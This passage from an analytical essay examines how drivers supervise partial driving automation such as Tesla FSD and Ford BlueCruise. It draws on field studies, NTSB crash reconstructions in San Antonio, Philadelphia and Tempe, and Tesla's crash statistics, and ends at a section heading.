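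Even taken at face value, a count of zero does not rule out a risk that would matter in a large fleet. By the usual statistical rule, no late responses in 8,729 situations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,900, or one late response every 37,500 Autopilot miles. At that rate, a person who drives 1,000 miles a month on Autopilot would respond late about once every three years and would seem safe. A million drivers like this would respond late more than 26,000 times a month.

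### A month with attention reminders

Tesla now offers FSD to nearly every new customer, so it matters how drivers behave in their first weeks with such a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, studied this with MIT. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of 14 people who had never driven with partial automation. Each received a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

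The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing small movements of the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. A driver who ignored this for up to 15 seconds heard a tone and then more tones. Finally the car sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

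Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the participants received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. In 98 percent of cases they responded to the silent message before the first tone. Their behavior changed over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the silent message, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
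| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned the timing of the warnings. They let the silent reminder appear more often but rarely let it escalate to the alarm. In the fourth week they responded to the reminder no faster than in the first, and after it disappeared they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner. In the periods around the reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent looking down or behind them rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities such as eating or handling a phone.

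The reminders prevented long lapses, which are probably the most dangerous, and Mueller and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that firm consequences can shape behavior. But drivers treated the reminders as a limit on how long they could do something else. A driver could nudge the wheel now and then as absently as Bainbridge's plant operators filled in their logs.

The design of the reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers spent 77 percent of their time looking at the road before a silent reminder, but only 56 percent while it was showing, because they looked at the central screen to read it. In about half of the cases, they already had a hand on the wheel and the car had failed to detect it, so a reminder could distract a driver who was already holding the wheel and watching the road.

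Lockouts were much more common than the researchers had expected. Four of the 14 drivers had 16 between them, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds after a lockout. Even a small share of drivers like the one with 12 lockouts may account for much of a fleet's risk, which an average can hide. A brief demonstration by sales staff is unlikely to identify these drivers.

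With so few participants, the rates are rough. The 262 reminders per 1,000 miles, for example, could plausibly be anything from 158 to 435. The researchers analyzed only the seconds around each reminder, so they can't say whether people also paid less attention during the rest of the trip. In about a third of the silent reminders, they couldn't see where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and four weeks may be too short for habits to settle. However, Mueller and colleagues add that field studies of other makes have also linked partial automation with more multitasking, so the tendency is probably not limited to Tesla or to these 14 people.

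### What happens in the seconds after a takeover

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied how drivers take over from the automation, gathering 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in cars of 23 makes. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the automation disengaged and the ten seconds after. The drivers had equipment running openpilot, an open-source driving system, which either drove the car or recorded while the factory system drove. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips.

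The researchers set aside takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. For these, they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

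It would be easy to conclude that drivers intervene too late, but the mathematics allows a more innocent explanation. Call the gap s, the closing speed c and the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed b. As Wang and Zhou show, the time to collision starts to rise only when

b > c² / s

Avoiding a collision takes only half as much braking as keeping the time to collision from falling, provided that the driver keeps it up. Suppose a car is 40 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes enough to reduce the closing speed by 2 meters per second every second, the car stops gaining when it is still 15 meters away. Yet the time to collision first falls to about 3.9 seconds, because preventing the fall would take a reduction of c²/s, which is 2.5 meters per second every second at the start. Gentle but adequate braking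 would therefore produce some of the decline that Wang and Zhou measured.

The 749 cases classed as safety-critical are more worrying. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40 percent of those the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30 percent, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded signals. The recordings can't show why, but they suggest that drivers sometimes take over from a car that has not properly registered what is in front of it, and that they may do so with little time to spare.

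Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of how these drivers brake when driving by hand. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than the model predicted for manual driving. People may supervise by comparing the car with what they would do themselves, but including this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

They also found that in 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it mostly reflects the fact that pressing the brake switches the system off, rather than the driver's foresight.

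Like Fridman and colleagues, Wang and Zhou studied only occasions when somebody took over. They had video of the road but not of the driver, so they could not check whether the late interventions followed a glance at a phone. People who install openpilot equipment are also likely to know more about driver assistance than the average buyer.

### Owners' reasons for intervening

In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla users why they took over from the automation, which cameras can't record. Of these users, 82 percent had both Autopilot and FSD Beta. Many of their reasons were sound from a safety standpoint. They intervened when the car steered erratically or toward traffic in the next lane, when it was about to run a red light, and in bad weather or on unusual roads where they expected the automation to fail.

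Users also took over for reasons that had little to do with danger, such as being in a hurry, enjoying driving, having an uncomfortable passenger or feeling embarrassed by the car in front of other drivers. As a side effect, these interventions may give owners the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended.

After a software update, some users stopped using the system for a while, and others went out to test its limits. Of the users interviewed, the second group came closest to the public beta's idea of a customer as tester. They deliberately sought out situations in which the car might fail. An engineer would want anyone doing this to have a test plan, a closed course and a colleague in the car.

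The researchers recruited respondents through online communities such as Reddit and Tesla Motors Club. Of the respondents, 91 percent were men and 30 percent worked as engineers. Because they were enthusiasts in the early years of FSD, the interviews give a good idea of the range of reasons for intervening but not of how common each reason is among today's subscribers.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, returned to 99 of these interviews to examine how feelings of safety and trust related to what the car did. They searched for passages that mentioned both a driving task, such as braking, and a feeling of safety or trust, and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had not in all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, nor in 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe.

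People gave two kinds of explanation for feeling safe when the car did something unwanted. Some relied on their own ability to correct it, as a supervisor should. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked if the car was slow to stop at a sign. Others assumed the car's decision was better than their own. One said the car moved into lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be, so often that "it can't be coincidence."

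The second attitude is risky because a clever decision and a mistake can look the same at first. A driver who has learned that the car's odd choices usually work out has a reason to wait when it makes a bad choice. Many of the drivers who looked at the obstacle on Volvo's test track and hit it had been waiting like this. Suryana and colleagues counted passages rather than people, and searched for particular words appearing close together, so the 13 cases show only that the attitude exists.

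Owners share some habits with professional safety drivers. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) summarize a study by Chu and others of 26 safety drivers, who had learned to brake or steer in anticipation, take over early and rely on tips from their peers. Owners also report the first two habits, and the forums can provide the tips. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that owners are still vulnerable, because they are responsible for the car's behavior without the training, stable information or control that the job requires. The point about stable information is especially convincing because Tesla releases updates so often.

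### What owners believe the system can do

Dikmen surveyed early Tesla owners and found that they trusted the automation highly, even though failures were common, and felt comfortable dealing with them. These owners knew that the car made mistakes, so the evidence only partly supports the idea that people supervise badly because they think the car needs no supervision.

*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot*, an interview study, found that most participants' initial ideas roughly matched what Autopilot could do. But some were confused about where they could use it, particularly in cities, and some misunderstood their role as monitors. Instruction could correct such mistakes, and the researchers recommended training for new drivers.

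Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users said they did other things at the wheel more often when the automation was on, and thought it was safer to do them then than when driving by hand. This belief is harder to correct because it may well be right for a single glance at a phone. A car that keeps its lane is safer than one that nobody is steering. But the belief also encourages more and longer glances, which can cancel the advantage. The same survey found that many owners misunderstood lockouts, including some whose own cars used them.

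Musk has blamed serious accidents on overconfidence among experienced users rather than ignorance. The Drive quotes him as saying, "It's not a lack of understanding of what Autopilot can do." He gave no data there, but the observations in this section are mostly consistent with his claim. Google's volunteers had signed a promise to pay attention, and IIHS's participants had an hour and a half of training. Both groups knew they had to pay attention, but many of them failed to once they had seen the car drive well.

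### Sleeping drivers and the cabin camera

Most of this evidence predates Tesla's use of cameras to monitor drivers. The cars in the IIHS study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to judge attention. Tesla now tracks the driver's eyes and head as well as the steering. A camera should make it harder to look at a phone while resting a hand on the wheel, so the figures from the Autopilot studies may overstate how much FSD drivers look away. But FSD drives far better than Autopilot did, and it drives on city streets, which could lead drivers to look away more.

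Most independent measurements with camera monitoring come from other systems. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 drivers using General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on highways and tracks the driver's gaze. When the system switched itself off, drivers took shorter looks at the road and kept glancing between the road and the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened. A camera can ensure that a driver is looking ahead when a problem begins, but the driver may then look down. In the simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues, people who received gaze warnings still looked away for about a fifth of each trip.

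None of these researchers filmed FSD owners under the current monitoring. Apart from Tesla's own attention figures, most public evidence of how these owners behave comes from what they and other drivers post online. NBC News found 43 videos of owners "asleep or otherwise distracted" while driving, 17 of them posted in 2026. It also found that drivers in California had received 13 citations. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported the findings after a congressman wrote to the government about them. The headline goes further than NBC's description, which does not say that all 43 drivers were asleep.

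The videos and the owners' statements show that some people sleep while FSD drives and that some evade the monitoring, but they can't establish how many. People film and share what is unusual, some clips may be staged, and most drivers who doze off do so with nobody watching. The 43 videos are few compared with 1.74 million subscriptions, but they aren't a complete count, and nobody has made one. A useful rate would need a random sample of trips with video of the driver. MIT has begun to follow Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods, which could come closer to that.

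Popa also quotes an owner who told NBC about sleeping with FSD switched on: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." He is only one driver, but he describes the mechanism that Bainbridge's irony depends on, because he stopped watching the car as it improved.

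## What crash investigations found about the human supervisor

Most lapses of attention end without harm, so researchers who film ordinary drivers record very few crashes. Crash investigators start with the lapses that caused harm. In the United States, the most detailed reports on partial automation come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. It cannot write rules or order a recall, but the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can do both.

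### How the Board reconstructs a crash

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes involving Fords, shows the method most clearly. The airbag control module had stored the car's speed, pedal use and steering for the five seconds before impact. Other modules held data on what the automation had detected and where the driver had been looking. Investigators fitted laser scans of the wrecked cars together to find how they had collided. They examined a tail-light filament, which stretches if it is hot when a crash jolts it, and concluded that the light had been on. They also gathered phone records, blood tests, police video and interviews, and calculated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

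Crash investigators depend heavily on the manufacturer. No federal rule requires carmakers to record what a Level 2 system was doing before a crash, and Ford had to retrieve and decrypt much of the data with tools that are not on sale. Without Ford's help, the investigators could not even have established that the automation was on. In one of the two cars, the main automation module recorded nothing about the crash, and nobody could determine why.

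Each report ends with a "probable cause," the Board's judgment of what best explains the crash, usually followed by contributing factors. This judgment does not settle legal liability, and US law bars the parties to a damages suit from using the report as evidence.

The line between a cause and a contributing factor is partly a matter of convention. In one of the Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the car responded to a stopped vehicle. The Board named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the car's inability to detect the vehicle as a contributing factor, although a response from either could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. These labels follow the division of work at Level 2, which makes the driver responsible for noticing hazards, and do not measure how much each failure mattered.

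### From Williston to Mountain View

The Board's first case of this kind was a crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer that was turning left across its lanes. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. It measured driver engagement by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it detected force for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of that time.

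The Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports that the Board also criticized Autopilot's design, which had allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. From the start, the Board treated the supervisor's failure as something a manufacturer could make more or less likely.

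In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and struck the end of a barrier. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB also investigated a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, and one that drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash similar to the one at Williston. It found that the probable cause in each of these cases included driver inattention or distraction due to overreliance on the automation.

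The evidence of driver inattention was uneven. At Mountain View, investigators could show what the driver had been doing instead of watching. In the other cases, they inferred that the driver had disengaged from his failure to respond to an obvious hazard in time. But some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to act. A driver who sees a truck and waits for the car to brake leaves the same record as one who never sees it, since neither brakes nor steers. Some of what the Board called inattention may therefore have been drivers wrongly expecting the car to act. The two Ford crashes allow a closer look because these cars had a camera pointed at the driver.

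### San Antonio: one second of road in the last five

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, provided they keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E gave a first alert after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the car added more urgent alerts and finally braked.

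At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in this mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was traveling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the speed limit, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Board could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas.

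The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. Streetlights lit the highway, traffic was sparse, and he had a clear line of sight for about 400 meters, which the car would have covered in 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of him without automation had changed lanes in time to avoid the same Honda.

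The monitoring module recorded his gaze in the last five seconds. The distances below follow from the car's speed, which was almost constant.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Distance to the Honda at the start of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 m |
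| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The glance that began 120 meters from the point of impact was probably his last chance to stop. At his speed, the car needed about 57 meters to stop under full braking, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 50 before braking. By his next glance, he could still have swerved or reduced the force of the impact, but he could not have stopped in time.

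Such short looks can be enough for someone who expects a hazard. In one experiment that NTSB cites, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect most of the hazards from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, and people given a brief look missed 57 percent of the obvious hazards. A driver on a nearly empty highway at night is much closer to the second situation.

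The monitoring software classed this driver as attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Its timer restarted whenever it detected a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4 percent of the time. Ford's camera measured something more relevant than Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor did, but a driver could satisfy it with almost as little effort.

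The car had alerted the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 meters ahead and in clear view. He must have looked up, because the alert ends only when the software detects the driver looking at the road. Within three seconds, his eyes were back on the screen. The alert got him to look at the road, but he still did not notice the stopped car.

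A stricter system might have helped. Euro NCAP's current protocol calls for an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. Under that protocol, the later alert would have come at least two seconds sooner. The cumulative limit might also have triggered another alert, depending on how long he looked at the road between glances away. But he had just ignored the purpose of two alerts, and similar limits did not keep everyone out of danger in the simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues.

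About two weeks after the crash, the driver told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but that "he was definitely paying attention to the road." He may have believed this, but his answer is a reason to be cautious about interviews and surveys in which owners describe how carefully they supervise.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the other two cars died, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked or steered.

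For the full five seconds before the impact, the monitoring software recorded that the 23-year-old driver was looking through the windshield and classed her as attentive with high confidence. However, a photograph that the camera took two seconds before the crash shows her forearms on the steering wheel and the lower edge of a dark, rectangular object in her left hand.

The investigators suspected that the driver had been using a phone and tested whether the system could have missed it. They put a man in the driver's seat of a stationary Mach-E, matched his posture to the photograph and had him hold a phone at the top of the wheel, just out of the camera's view. When he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera sat low on the steering column and pointed at his face, so it could measure the direction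 of his gaze but not detect an object blocking his view.

The test used one person, who was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that the system could make this mistake, but not that the driver was reading her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone to check for other uses. The Board therefore wrote that phone use was likely, and that the system "would have permitted" it without an alert.

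The Philadelphia crash is also weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash, because the driver was drunk, and drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation. The Board estimated the driver's blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment, so the system kept operating with a driver who was unfit to supervise it.

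The hazard was difficult for other drivers too. A driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. That car may also have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver for part of the approach, but the Board could not determine for how long because the Ford's automation module kept only two seconds of data. Because of the curve in the road, she had at most about five seconds to see the Elantra at 72 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. The Board listed the speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the limit in a work zone.

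### What an unfinished product adds

Ford sold BlueCruise as a finished product, with safeguards the Board had earlier urged other carmakers to adopt. The system allowed hands-free driving only on suitable highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. Consumer Reports and IIHS had rated it favorably against its competitors. Two of its users still failed in much the same way as earlier drivers using Autopilot, whose steering function Tesla called a beta. Much of the danger therefore comes from asking a person to watch a machine that seldom needs help, whether or not it is labeled a beta.

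Systems that aren't in beta also collect data. Drivers had to agree to share data with Ford before they first used BlueCruise, although they could withdraw later. Both cars in these crashes were sending Ford data to help it evaluate the system.

Whether a system is a beta affects what anyone can know about its errors. BlueCruise had a serious limitation that Ford understood well. Above 65 mph, its cruise control was designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for them at high speed is dangerous. Ford also did not expect the separate emergency braking system to react to a stopped car at night at highway speed. The limitation was stable enough that Ford could have explained it to every buyer in one sentence, but the owner's manual did not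 say that the cruise control would ignore such vehicles.

The maker of a beta can't write the equivalent sentence for errors it hasn't found yet. Both Fords still ran their factory software, so an owner could in principle have learned over two years how it behaved. Tesla's frequent updates make that difficult for FSD owners. FSD also drives on city streets, where the errors are more varied and more of the people in danger are on foot. Those risks result from where Tesla lets customers use the system, so removing the beta label would not change them.

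This comparison is based on reasoning about the designs, because no two investigated crashes differ only in whether the product was finished. Ford did not disclose a known limitation of its finished product, so a finished product does not guarantee an informed supervisor.

### Tempe: a paid operator who also failed

In an earlier case, a professional was supervising an unfinished system. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was on, and the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The Board concluded that the operator had failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone.

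Uber had trained this operator and was paying her to watch, so training and pay are not enough to make someone a safe supervisor. Anyone who proposes a training course for customers has to explain why it would work better for them than Uber's training did for her.

The case involves one operator and offers no comparison with untrained people doing the same work or with the many test drives that ended safely, so it does not show that training is useless. The Board also faulted Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier and whose managers could review video of their operators but rarely did. The Board counted this weak oversight and the lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Later industry guidance for safety drivers is meant to address these gaps.

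Customers who supervise a beta are like the Uber operator in the way that mattered most, because nobody effectively checks on them either. A manufacturer can at most build a monitoring system into the car, and the Ford crashes show that such a system can easily fail to detect a driver who is not watching the road.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to have been the main problem in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new, it had covered almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB judged that he understood BlueCruise and its limits. The NTSB's broader claim that unfamiliarity was not a factor in any of its Level 2 cases is too strong, because according to the same report, nobody could determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with her car. Familiarity is also different from training, since someone can use a system for years without practicing how to respond when it fails.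 Still, the NTSB's view that good experiences teach drivers to pay less attention fits what the laboratory and field studies found.

Shorter shifts would not obviously have helped. The crashes came about 16 minutes into the drive in Philadelphia, 19 in Tempe and 26 in San Antonio, all within Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The two sober supervisors had turned to something else, rather than lapsing after a long period of careful watching.

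### A driver who overrode the system

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Marta Avila, a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had been using FSD, and Avila's family sued both the driver and Tesla. Those facts alone would suggest that the automation failed and the driver supervising it did not catch the error.

The NTSB's preliminary report in July found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode FSD, and that the car had reached more than 70 mph, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). This agreed with local law enforcement's earlier findings, according to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026). Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) noted that the findings supported Tesla's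 argument that the driver's action had caused the crash.

A system's use shortly before a crash is weak evidence that the system caused it. This matters for any count of such crashes, because the federal reporting order covers serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, even if the driver had taken full control of the speed.

An override does not prove that the driver caused the crash, because a driver who grabs the wheel a second before impact may be reacting to a danger the automation created. In the Katy crash, the pedal position shows that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. People sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and a driver whose feet have both been idle may be more prone to that mistake, although no evidence shows that it happened in this crash. The NTSB's July findings were preliminary and did not include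 a probable cause. NHTSA was also investigating (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### Strong on mechanisms, silent on rates

A single well-documented crash can show how a failure happens. The San Antonio data prove that a driver can look at a screen for four of five seconds while the car records him as attentive. Another laboratory could repeat the phone test in an afternoon. Both results hold regardless of how many drivers behave this way.

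The crash reports cannot show how often such failures occur or whether partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes. Answering either question would require data on all the crashes and on the trips that ended safely. The NTSB investigates only a few crashes, and it can learn of relevant ones by luck. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum that Ford's staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month from the NTSB, which knew about it because a state police officer had asked whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. Investigators do not open a file when a driver looks up from the screen in time, or when the automation brakes for a car that the driver has missed.

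The Board's finding of inattention or distraction in every Level 2 case is also weak evidence of how common inattention is among drivers using these systems. In each case, the car hit something that the Board judged an attentive driver could have avoided or at least tried to avoid. Attentive drivers usually do avoid such crashes, so they seldom appear among the cases. Inattention would therefore look nearly universal among such cases even if only one driver in ten thousand had stopped watching the road.

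## What crash statistics can and cannot show

Tesla collects both crash and mileage data from its cars, so it can calculate crash rates that investigators cannot, and the rates it publishes strongly favor FSD. However, the crash rate of a supervised system measures the car and the driver together. If the driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the car failed to detect, the car's error does not add to the crash count.

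The earlier model of missed errors shows how much this can hide. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, implies that North American Teslas using FSD had about 0.2 crashes per million miles in 2025 that were serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint. Suppose, for simplicity, that every error the driver misses causes such a crash and that nothing else does. Very different cars could then produce the same rate:

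| Dangerous errors per million miles (illustrative) | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 200 |

People driving newer Teslas by hand had about 0.5 such crashes per million miles. Without a supervisor, the car in the top row would crash twice as often as they did, and the car in the bottom row 400 times as often. The combined rate doesn't show how safe the driver would be alone either, because the car also prevents some of the driver's mistakes.

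In November 2025, Musk showed Tesla's shareholders a chart of a claimed 85 percent reduction in crashes with FSD. "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive," he said, according to a Reuters article that Carrier Management reprinted, but he wanted to look closely at the safety statistics first. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed texting. Musk overlooked that Tesla collected the statistics while its cars were warning drivers to watch the road, so they can't show what would happen if the warnings stopped.

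In the dashboard, Tesla argues against judging FSD only by how well it performs maneuvers, because the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring of the driver also contribute to safety. That is a reasonable defense of a supervised product, but it also means Tesla can't use the dashboard's figures as evidence that the car would be safe without a driver.

### Tesla's comparison of its own cars

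The dashboard is the most detailed evidence Tesla has published on FSD. Its main crash data cover North America from January to October 2025. They include 1.9 billion miles driven on FSD and 25 billion miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer.

Tesla calls a crash "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. A "minor" crash changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off such a restraint. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment.

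Major crashes were less frequent with FSD on every type of road. In the table, a ratio of 0.55 means 45 percent fewer crashes per mile, and the range shows the statistical uncertainty.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major crashes per million miles, FSD | Major crashes per million miles, manual | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
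| Arterial road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access road | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

Minor crashes were 48 to 59 percent less frequent, and automatic emergency braking activated 73 to 84 percent less often per mile. The FSD group had 382 major crashes, too many for chance to explain the difference.

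The dashboard also allows a rough test of Bainbridge's irony, the worry that drivers relax as the machine improves. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major crashes with FSD on urban collectors fell by 43 percent. Minor crashes fell by about 40 percent on all three non-highway road types. Unless the mix of drivers or trips changed greatly, better software more than made up for any loss of attention on these roads.

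There was no clear improvement on highways, where the car needs the least help. The major crash rate there rose by 17 percent, but there were only 29 such crashes in 2024, so the true change could have been anything from a 21 percent fall to a 75 percent rise. Manual driving on highways did not become clearly safer or more dangerous either. These figures are consistent with drivers paying less attention on highways, but do not show that they did.

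Tesla also reports that its engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a major or minor crash "due to FSD (Supervised) performance." This adds little, because at North American rates, manual drivers would average about 1.6 major and minor crashes combined over that distance and would have none about one time in five. The drivers were also trained employees, and the count excludes crashes that Tesla did not attribute to FSD.

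### How road type can create a benefit

Crash rates differ so much between roads that a comparison can favor automation even if it does nothing. Suppose that everyone, with or without automation, has 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 in cities. Drivers use the automation mostly on highways, which make up 90 percent of assisted miles but only 30 percent of manual miles. The averages are then:

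assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

manual: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

Manual driving appears 2.4 times as dangerous, although the automation has prevented no crashes. This is confounding, in which a third factor, the type of road, influences both when people use the system and how often they crash.

This effect also appears in Tesla's data, but it is much smaller than in this example. Across all road types combined, the FSD group had 61 percent fewer major crashes per mile than the manual group. To adjust for road type, one can apply the manual crash rate for each type of road to the miles FSD drove there. This predicts about 752 major crashes, and the 382 that occurred are 49 percent fewer. Road type therefore accounts for some of the apparent benefit, but after the adjustment the manual crash rate is still about twice the FSD rate.

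Other factors could have the same effect. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose when to use FSD based on these conditions. It describes its results as associations rather than estimates of what FSD causes.

Owners' choices about when to use FSD would have to depend heavily on driving conditions to explain the whole difference in crash rates. Suppose that difficult conditions, such as heavy rain at night, make a crash five times as likely and account for 30 percent of manual miles. For FSD to have no benefit, their share of FSD miles would have to be as low as about 3 percent. Owners do take over in bad weather and on unusual roads, as Nordhoff and De Winter found, but probably not consistently enough to make the share that low.

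Differences between the two groups of cars and drivers could explain more. The manual group includes older Teslas without Hardware 4 and owners who never chose to use FSD, who may differ from FSD users in age, experience or caution. The dashboard does not adjust for any of these differences, and even small effects could add up if several push in the same direction. The dashboard makes it plausible that an average owner using FSD crashes less than one driving by hand, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

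### Warnings before lane changes

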